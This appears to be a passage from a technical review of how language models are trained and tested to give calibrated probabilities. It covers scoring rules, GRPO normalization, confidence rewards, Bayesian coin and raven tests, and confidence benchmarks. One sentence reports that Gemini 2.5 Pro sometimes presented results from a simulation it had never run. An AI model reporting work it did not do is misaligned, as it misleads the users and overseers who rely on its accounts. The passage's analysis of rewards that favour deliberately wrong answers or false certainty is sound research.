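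The main comparison rests on one training run per reward, so chance may explain some of the differences. The researchers repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each. The ECE averaged 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, but the worst log run (0.063) was slightly worse than the best Brier run (0.059). These results favor the log reward but aren't conclusive. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

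They also took the median of five forecasts from the same model. For the Brier version, this lowered the Brier loss from 0.165 to 0.161 but raised the ECE slightly, from 0.057 to 0.060. Taking the median reduces random variation between forecasts, but it doesn't remove the systematic error they share.

### Floors and clipping

*AlphaBet* trains a language model to search for news and forecast events, using a log reward that counts any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. This floor makes the log score improper. Turtel and colleagues instead clip the forecast itself before scoring it.

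Suppose an event's true chance is 0.0005. With the floor, reporting 0 is penalized no more than honestly reporting 0.0005 if the event happens, and 0.0005 less if it doesn't. Clipping changes both reports to 0.001, so they get the same score whether or not the event happens.

| Report when the true chance is 0.0005 | Expected log loss, no limit | With a floor | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 |
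| 0.0005 (honest) | 0.00430 | 0.00395 | 0.00445 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.00345 | 0.00445 |

The floor distorts forecasts even for events with a chance above 0.001. If the true chance is a small δ, an honest report has an expected loss of about δ + δ ln(1/δ), while a report of 0 has an expected loss of δ ln(1/0.001). The reward therefore favors reporting 0 over reporting honestly whenever δ is below about 2.7 times the floor, or 0.27%. Many of the accidents and disasters that people most want a forecaster to take seriously are in this range.

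With clipping, all forecasts below 0.001 earn the same reward, so training neither rewards nor penalizes false certainty beyond that point. Whether a model outputs 0.0005 or 0.0000001 then depends on something other than the reward. Developers who clip in training should therefore apply the same limits to the forecasts that users see. They could also use the Brier score, which needs no floor, as the *AlphaBet* researchers did for their main model, but it penalizes false certainty only mildly.

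### When the algorithm changes the reward

A proper score can also lose its effect inside the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with others at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division can change the direction in which training moves the forecasts on average, while *AlphaBet* proves that the subtraction does not.

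Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model's attempts include forecasts of 0.89 and 0.91. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the lower Brier loss, by 0.004. If it doesn't, the lower forecast has the lower loss, by 0.036. The second difference is nine times as large but occurs one ninth as often, so the two forecasts have the same average loss and the model stays at 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the losses makes the two differences the same size. Because the event happens nine times as often as not, training then pushes the forecast up.

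In *AlphaBet*'s formula, dividing by the standard deviation changes the target for each outcome k from its true probability q(k) to a value proportional to q(k)/σₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores when k occurs. (The algorithm adds a small constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero.) For a yes-or-no question and forecasts that vary only slightly, the target odds become the true odds multiplied by the forecast's odds. If the forecast and the true probability are both 90%, the target odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%. As the forecast rises towards this target, the target rises further. The same is true for the log score. With more than two outcomes, the distortion may instead flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

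The researchers checked this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They trained it with and without dividing by the standard deviation, using the Brier and log rewards. With both rewards, the division made the probabilities steadily worse as training went on, because they became too extreme. The share of questions on which the model's favorite outcome was correct hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

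Without the division, training on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket reduced the model's Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, so it can reach 2.) Some of the gain could have come from finding better news articles, so the researchers had the trained and untrained models forecast from the same articles. The trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. When the same model read both sets of articles, those found by the trained model reduced the loss by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the model getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

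### Rewards for answers and confidence together

Models that answer questions should give correct answers with suitable confidence. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded correct answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

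Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

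The log score doesn't have this second property. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p minus the entropy of p in natural logarithms. A 50% chance of being correct gives 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gives 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. Clipping the confidence at 0.001 and 0.999 makes the log score bounded, but the reward for a correct answer would then have to be more than 6.9.

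Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer, so the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
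|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row seems to state 100% every time. If it did, its ECE would equal its error rate, and in the table both are 0.37 on the similar questions and 0.46 on the others. Its Brier losses also match these figures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The ECE on similar questions fell from 0.53 only because the answers improved.

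Most of the gain in the third row came from the reward, and the rest came from an instruction to analyze the uncertainty before stating a confidence. On similar questions, the same instruction reduced the ECE of the model trained only for correctness just from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier penalty still achieved 0.09 without the analysis.

The researchers also left the correctness-only model unchanged and trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. The second model's estimates had an ECE of 0.07 on similar questions and 0.24 on the other datasets, nearly as good as the combined reward. A much simpler estimator, which used the first model's internal activity, had ECEs of 0.10 and 0.38. Whichever method is used, calibration on familiar questions is a poor guide to calibration on other questions.

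An ECE of 0.21 is also still high. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be correct, so its probabilities added up to more than 1. The reward is calculated for one answer at a time, without comparing probabilities across answers. Averaging several confidence estimates for the same answer helped only modestly, because the estimates were already similar.

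### Confidence habits before training

A reward can correct a bad confidence level only if the model sometimes produces a better one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also had high confidence. The paper calls this starting distribution the "confidence prior". It describes how often a model outputs each confidence level, so it isn't a Bayesian prior.

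If the model states confidence level i with probability πᵢ, and that level has an expected reward uᵢ, the training signal for level i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 in 99.9% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest. The honest level, 0.3, has a much better expected Brier reward (−0.21 compared with −0.63), but the training signal in its favor is only about 0.0004. The signal would be 0.11 if the model used the two levels equally often. In a group of eight attempts, 0.3 has less than a 1% chance of appearing at all. So a very low starting probability slows learning here much as a very low prior does under Bayes' rule, and a level the model never outputs gets no signal.

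Wang and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the combined reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but its stated confidence was still concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10 points lower. The training algorithm they describe also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which may have contributed to the problem.

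Their remedy is to train the model further on written examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. The average target is 0.2, equal to the success rate. Label smoothing also replaces 0 and 1 with softer targets, but it moves the average towards an even split. With the smoothing parameter ε at 0.1, an event that happens 99% of the time gets an average target of about 94%.

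The examples use every target value equally often, so the model practices stating low and middling confidence as well as high. When an example contains a wrong answer, the model trains only on the confidence, not on the mistaken reasoning. Adding this round before the combined reward reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of questions, without lowering average accuracy. It also reduced the ECE with four other confidence-training methods.

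These targets can still be too extreme. Before the balancing step, 61% of them were exactly 0 or 1, because the model often got all 50 answers right or all 50 wrong. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 95% chance of getting all 50 right, and each of those answers would then get a target of exactly 1. Add-one smoothing would have put the estimated success rate at 51/52, or about 98%.

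## Tests with a computable right answer

### What a clean record can prove

Fifty correct answers out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. If a model makes independent mistakes at rate p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that such a record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

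The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used this calculation to check a language model that vetted their test questions. They reviewed 50 of the question groups it had approved, found no mistakes and put its error rate at no more than 5.82%.

| Claimed reliability | Cases needed, with no failures |
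|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed to support a probability of 99.9% from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The cases also have to be independent and similar to those the model will handle in use. Nobody has three million such cases for forecasts of rare disasters.

Universal claims are even harder to test, because a frequency test needs some claims to be confirmed as true, and no observation can confirm an open-ended one. Someone who collected 1,000 universal claims and waited could count the refuted ones, but the rest would be a mix of true claims and false ones whose exceptions nobody had found.

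Probability theory can sometimes supply the right answer. If a task specifies the prior and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, researchers can calculate the posterior and compare a model's answer with it on a single question, even when the posterior is 0.999999. If the task leaves the prior open, the theory still rules out some combinations of answers.

### Coins and invented proteins

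The simplest such task is predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that small open language models gave to "heads" as the next word. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect on those without instruction training, which mostly gave heads a probability between 60% and 80% whatever the prompt said. Showing the models flips reduced the error much more, although some remained even after 100 flips.

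Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips. The models' probabilities fairly closely followed a version of Bayes' rule that discounts older flips. In this version, the reasoner keeps one count for heads and another for tails, multiplies both by a factor γ slightly below 1 before each new flip, and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The probability of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts.

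Discounting can produce extreme predictions because it also discounts the imaginary observations that represent the prior. Suppose γ is 0.95 and both counts start at 1, as under the uniform prior. After 100 heads in a row, the discounted rule gives tails a probability of about 0.03%, compared with about 1% under Laplace's rule. Gupta and colleagues fitted the discount to mixed sequences, so it would take another experiment to show whether models treat unbroken runs this way.

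In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence on mixed sequences too. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a reasoner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 74.5%. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100%.

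Some of this could be a result of how the question was asked. The researchers asked the models to predict the next flip and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best prediction for every flip. A model trained to give the best answer could therefore put 99% on "heads" while representing the coin's bias correctly. Also asking the models to state a probability would help to distinguish a wrong estimate of the bias from a choice of the best answer.

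A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one reasoner has seen one head and one tail, and another has seen 500 of each. With a uniform prior, both give heads a probability of 50%. If both then see 12 heads in 16 new flips, the first moves to 70% and the second to 50.4%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses this kind of design, adding 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes to a coin's record before asking for the next one. The same method could test whether a probability of 99% is based on a long record or on almost no evidence.

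More complicated tasks show how much a model gains from working through the problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a set of fictional worlds with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and the probability distributions needed, and the model has to identify a hidden protein from experimental results. When five open models answered without writing out any reasoning, their probabilities soon moved far from the exact posterior. Each model's final probability for the true class averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

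With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version, the posterior had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, correctly proposed a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the right answer.

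This experiment measured error as the relative entropy of the exact posterior from the model's probabilities. This measure becomes infinite if a model gives 0 to a class that is still possible given the evidence, so the researchers raised such probabilities to one in a million. If the exact posterior for a class is 10%, giving that class either 0 or one in a million therefore adds about 1.15 to the model's error.

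Near-perfect scores on ProteinWorld show that models can apply Bayes' rule when given the prior, but people who ask whether a drug is safe don't supply one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that compare small networks with exact posteriors. Agreement in these controlled tasks shows that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction, but not that training updates the network's weights by Bayes' rule.

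### Probabilities that have to fit together

When nobody knows the right probability, researchers can ask several related questions and check the answers against each other. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list conditions of this kind, including:

- A claim and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same claim have the same probability.
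- If one claim implies another, the first is no more probable than the second.
- The probabilities of A and B add up to the same total as those of "A or B" and "A and B".

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke such rules, and in ways that resembled human errors. They suggest an explanation from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. It proposes that a person estimates a probability by imagining a few cases, then moves the frequency towards 50% because a few cases are weak evidence. With ten imagined cases and a uniform prior, this adjustment is Laplace's rule. An event that occurs in 10% of cases gets an average estimate of 16.7%. If the event is split into two equally likely parts, each part gets an average of 12.5%, for a total of 25%. The adjustment is sensible for any one estimate, but applying it separately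 to each causes the same problem as a fixed minimum probability.

Newer forecasting systems still make such errors. Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news searches. When it forecast an event and its negation separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 (root mean square). For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, the difference was about 0.47.

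The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. This reduced the typical gaps to about 0.07 and 0.15 and made the forecasts more accurate on events that had since resolved. Consistency alone did not guarantee better accuracy, since a language model without this training removed every violation when it reconciled the same forecasts but made the Brier score 4% worse. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, but logic doesn't determine which.

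The results depend heavily on whether the model can see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 groups of questions about future events. When each question had its own conversation, as when a user asks related questions weeks apart, nearly every model and type of rule produced contradictions that would support a Dutch book in most groups. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. With only 30 groups, even Gemma's result is compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

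Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a rule that matters for Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which would sometimes answer by averaging over possible explanations. The law of total probability says that

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where the sum covers every possible state z of something unobserved. In one item, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. From its record, the paper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The models answered each part in a separate conversation, and Potash compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. The gaps and errors below are averages in natural log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage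 points near 50%.

| Model | Gap between the model's own answers | Error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Every model's errors were larger than its inconsistencies, partly because some items used words such as "usually" instead of exact numbers. Within each model, the more inconsistent answers also had larger errors, so inconsistency is a useful warning when the truth is unknown. Asking the same question in three wordings showed that some of the inconsistency was noise. For GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, part of it persisted across wordings, so averaging repeated answers would not remove that part.

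Longer reasoning did not help. DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400. Among different wordings of the same question, those that led to more reasoning did not produce more consistent answers. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' finding, because they compared reasoning with no reasoning.

Potash's test doesn't cover extreme probabilities. The true answers all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because the law is too easy to satisfy near 0 and 1. The analysis also treats any answer above 0.99 as 0.99.

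Even a perfect score on consistency checks doesn't justify any extreme probability, because a system can be consistent and still be certain of falsehoods. For example, a system could invent one complete history of the world, give probability 1 to every sentence that is true in that history, and give 0 to all the others. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation would always add up to 1, and it would satisfy every other condition above, but it could be wrong about nearly everything.

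### Beliefs that drift

Another kind of test concerns how beliefs change over time. A Bayesian reasoner can expect to become more or less confident after seeing new evidence, but the possible changes must average out to zero. If it expected its probability to rise, it should already have raised it. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale:

expected next probability = current probability

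For example, after 20 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 21/22 chance of being black. If it is black, the probability for the following raven rises to 22/23, and if it isn't, the probability falls to 21/23. The average is

21/22 × 22/23 + 1/22 × 21/23 = 21/22

The likely change is a small rise and the unlikely one is a larger fall, and they cancel exactly.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models predict as a Bayesian reasoner would by showing them 50 coin flips and having them generate more. A model learns nothing about the coin from flips it invents, so its average prediction shouldn't move. Over 25 invented flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of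 error at each step builds up over a long sequence, so some drift is unsurprising. The models were from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

The discounted rule that fitted Gupta and colleagues' models satisfies the martingale equation, because discounting doesn't change the expected share of heads. But its total count never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), or 20 if γ is 0.95, so each new flip keeps moving the probability. A model that follows this rule and keeps generating its own flips will eventually produce only heads or only tails. It becomes certain without any evidence, yet the average probability across runs stays the same because some runs end in heads and others in tails.

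Falck and colleagues therefore also measured how widely the continuations varied. This spread should shrink as the model sees more real flips. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank too slowly, which is what discounting would produce. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to models that reason about a question and then revise their probability. It fits a straight line to many such revisions:

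change in probability = M × initial probability + constant

The slope M should be 0. If claims that start at 80% rise to 90% and claims that start at 20% fall to 10%, M is about 0.33. A positive slope means the model tends to strengthen whatever it believed at the start, and a negative slope means its beliefs tend to move towards the middle. A slope of 0 doesn't prove that the model reasons well, because a model that raised every probability by five points would also have a slope of 0.

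The score is also insensitive near the ends of the scale. Moving from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the odds by about 100 but changes the probability by less than one point, which barely affects the slope. Measuring changes in log-odds would not fix this, because a Bayesian's log-odds are not a martingale. Sample size is also a problem. A reasoner who is justifiably 99.9% confident should usually gain a little confidence and about once in 1,000 cases lose nearly all of it. Checking that the gains and losses balance requires enough cases to include these rare losses, so the sample must be as large as in the frequency test.

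### The raven test

None of these experiments tests judgments of how probable a law is after a number of favorable cases. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that compares language models' stated probabilities for a universal claim with a posterior, though one may exist. The nearest work tests other kinds of reasoning. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tests whether models told that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have a certain hormone extend this to a particular bear, which is an inference from the law to the instance. *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) tests whether models can tell from a list of a few objects' colors whether everything is blue. This question has a definite answer and requires no induction, but two early models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, couldn't reliably answer it even for lists of two and five objects respectively.

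An easy, direct test would be to tell a model that an island has exactly 100 ravens and that a random sample of 20 were all black, then ask for the probabilities that the next raven is black, that the next ten all are, and that all the remaining 80 are. The answers must not increase from the first to the third, because each event requires the one before it. The pattern of answers also indicates which prior the model behaves as if it had.

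| The model behaves as if | Next raven | Next ten | All remaining 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each raven is independently black with probability 1/2 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Each raven is independently black with probability 95% | 95.0% | 59.9% | 1.7% |
| It has a uniform prior on the proportion | 95.5% | 67.7% | 20.8% |
| It has Jeffreys's prior on the proportion | 97.6% | 81.8% | 44.9% |
| Half its prior is on the law and the rest is uniform | 99.8% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
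| One millionth of its prior is on the law and the rest is as in the first row | 75.6% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The first question alone is a poor guide, because a model that treats the ravens as independent at 95% and one with a uniform prior differ by only half a percentage point on the next raven, but by a factor of more than 12 on the whole population. In the last row, the second and third answers are almost equal because a run of ten more black ravens would be very unlikely if the law were false.

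Some answers in the right order are still impossible. If a model treats all the unseen ravens alike, the chance that at least one of the next m isn't black is at most m times the chance for a single raven. So

P(next m all black) ≥ 1 − m × P(next one not black)

A model that gives a 99.9% probability that the next raven is black must therefore give at least 99% that the next ten are all black and at least 92% that all 80 are. Answers of 99.9%, 95% and 50% to these three questions contradict each other, though each looks reasonably modest.

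A fourth question would test updating. If the next ten ravens also turn out black, the probability that the last 70 are black must equal the third answer divided by the second. Under the uniform prior, that is 20.8% divided by 67.7%, or about 31%.

The three questions reveal a prior but not whether it is a good one. They have a single right answer only if the prompt states how the population came about, for example that a computer chose the number of black ravens at random from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. Only the third row is then correct.

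Invented objects would suit the experiment better than real ravens, because models have read a great deal about ravens' color. Each question should have its own conversation, since Filbry and colleagues found that models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. The prompt should allow decimals so that a model can distinguish 99.8% from 100%. Researchers could also compare answers with and without written reasoning. A model that recognizes a textbook problem may apply Laplace's rule correctly and still judge universal claims quite differently when they come up in ordinary questions.

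The test should also include a case where an extreme answer is correct. If the sample contains 19 black ravens and one white one, the probability that all 100 ravens are black is exactly 0.

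## Observations of released models: confidence in answers

Without a raven test of released language models, the closest evidence is how often they are right when they state high confidence. Several research groups have checked this on questions with known answers, such as trivia and exam problems. On some of these tests, models whose stated confidence averaged more than 95% were wrong far more than 5% of the time.

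### Three readings of confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence in an answer in three ways:

- Token probabilities: the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of that exact text.
- Agreement: researchers ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match.
- Stated confidence: researchers ask the model how sure it is, and it replies with a number or a phrase.

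Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 50%, "The capital is Canberra" 30% and "Sydney" 20%. The most probable text has only a 50% chance, but if the question is repeated, about 80% of the answers will name Canberra. If the user then asks how sure the model is, it might output "95%". The model generates that number as text too, and need not calculate it from the 50% or the 80%.

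*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these readings aren't interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Each also has a weakness. Token probabilities measure how likely a text is, not how likely it is to be true. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will almost certainly give C as its final answer, even if the reasoning was poor. Agreement measures stability, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Stated confidence partly reflects how people write. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found that on one task, 91% of the confidence levels stated by chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined.

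Many companies don't reveal token probabilities, and asking every question ten times is expensive, so most recent studies of leading models test stated confidence.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions and kept them private, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Fifty questions require imagining how physical objects move, 50 require precise arithmetic, and 50 ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The other 50 ask about things the models have no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

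The prompt's instructions are to give an answer and a confidence level, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the questions three times. Guessing at random every time and reporting 25% gives an average Brier loss of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows selected results.

| | Accuracy | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
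| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Models that are about equally accurate can differ in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right almost equally often, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, isn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 had lower ECEs, but by no more than the variation between runs, and the models tied on Brier loss, the researchers' main measure.

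Longer reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier loss fell from 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was 0.121 at the highest. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they attempt a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was considerably worse calibrated afterwards, which suggests that a long argument can make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

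### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. These averages combine overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right on 36%. On reading comprehension questions from the SAT, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% and was right on 98%.

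For one of the six sets, the correct confidence can be computed from American life tables. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The models' confidence rose with the margin, but by too little. With a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, but the true chance was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, compared with a true chance of 92%. Reasoning models did much better than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15, though several of the reasoning models seem to have memorized the life tables.

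A calibration score therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions that its creators chose because they were too hard for the models of 2024. Scale AI, a data company that publishes results for the exam, measures calibration error as the root mean square gap between stated confidence and accuracy. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46. If they had claimed 100% confidence every time, the errors would have been 54 and 66. The same two models tied for first place on ConfidenceBench.

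### Answers stated at 95% and above

Some of the averages that Michael and colleagues report are high enough to show how reliable near-certainty was.

| Model | Questions | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Law school logic | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True-or-false trivia | 99.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | True-or-false trivia | 99.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Law school logic | 98.0% | 96.5% |
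| Claude Sonnet 4 | Checking supplied answers | 95.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Science trivia | 95.4% | 97.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 378 of the 2,503 true-or-false questions, while its stated confidence implied it would miss about 16. But on science trivia, it was right slightly more often than its stated confidence implied, so subtracting a fixed amount from that confidence can't correct it on both.

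Newer models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers models from six laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers but was right much less often, while Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. In one part of the test, the six models together gave a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. This figure doesn't measure calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that always gave a confidence of 90 would have been at or above 80 for all its wrong answers.

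In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chance of success at 62% on average but succeeded about 10% of the time. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap. If a model's estimates contain random errors, it will tend to pick problems whose difficulty it has underestimated.

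Tests of this kind become less informative as confidence approaches 100%. They need many questions and an answer key that is more reliable than the model. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, and a justified 99.99% will look overconfident. An independent review estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. The true-or-false questions may have a similar problem, since all five reasoning models scored between 83% and 86% on them. In addition, ConfidenceBench accepts only whole-number percentages, so a stated 100% may be a rounded 99.7%.

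Nearly all these questions also have settled answers, so they test how well a model judges its own recall and reasoning, not whether it has a sensible prior for things nobody has observed. The question about the kiosk in Madrid comes closest to testing a prior, because the model has to guess. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on such questions, although they were right more often than that. But someone had seen the kiosk, and the four options suggest an obvious starting probability. "All ravens are black" has no answer key or list of equally plausible alternatives, so a model could get a perfect score on ConfidenceBench whatever probability it gave to that law.

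### A small model that is always sure

Small models hardly vary their stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. It stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. Cacioli reports that other chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also stated near-maximum confidence for more than 90% of their answers.

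The network contained better information about whether its answers were correct than its stated confidence conveyed. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Using token probabilities instead raised this to 70%, and a simple estimator based on the network's internal activity reached 84%.

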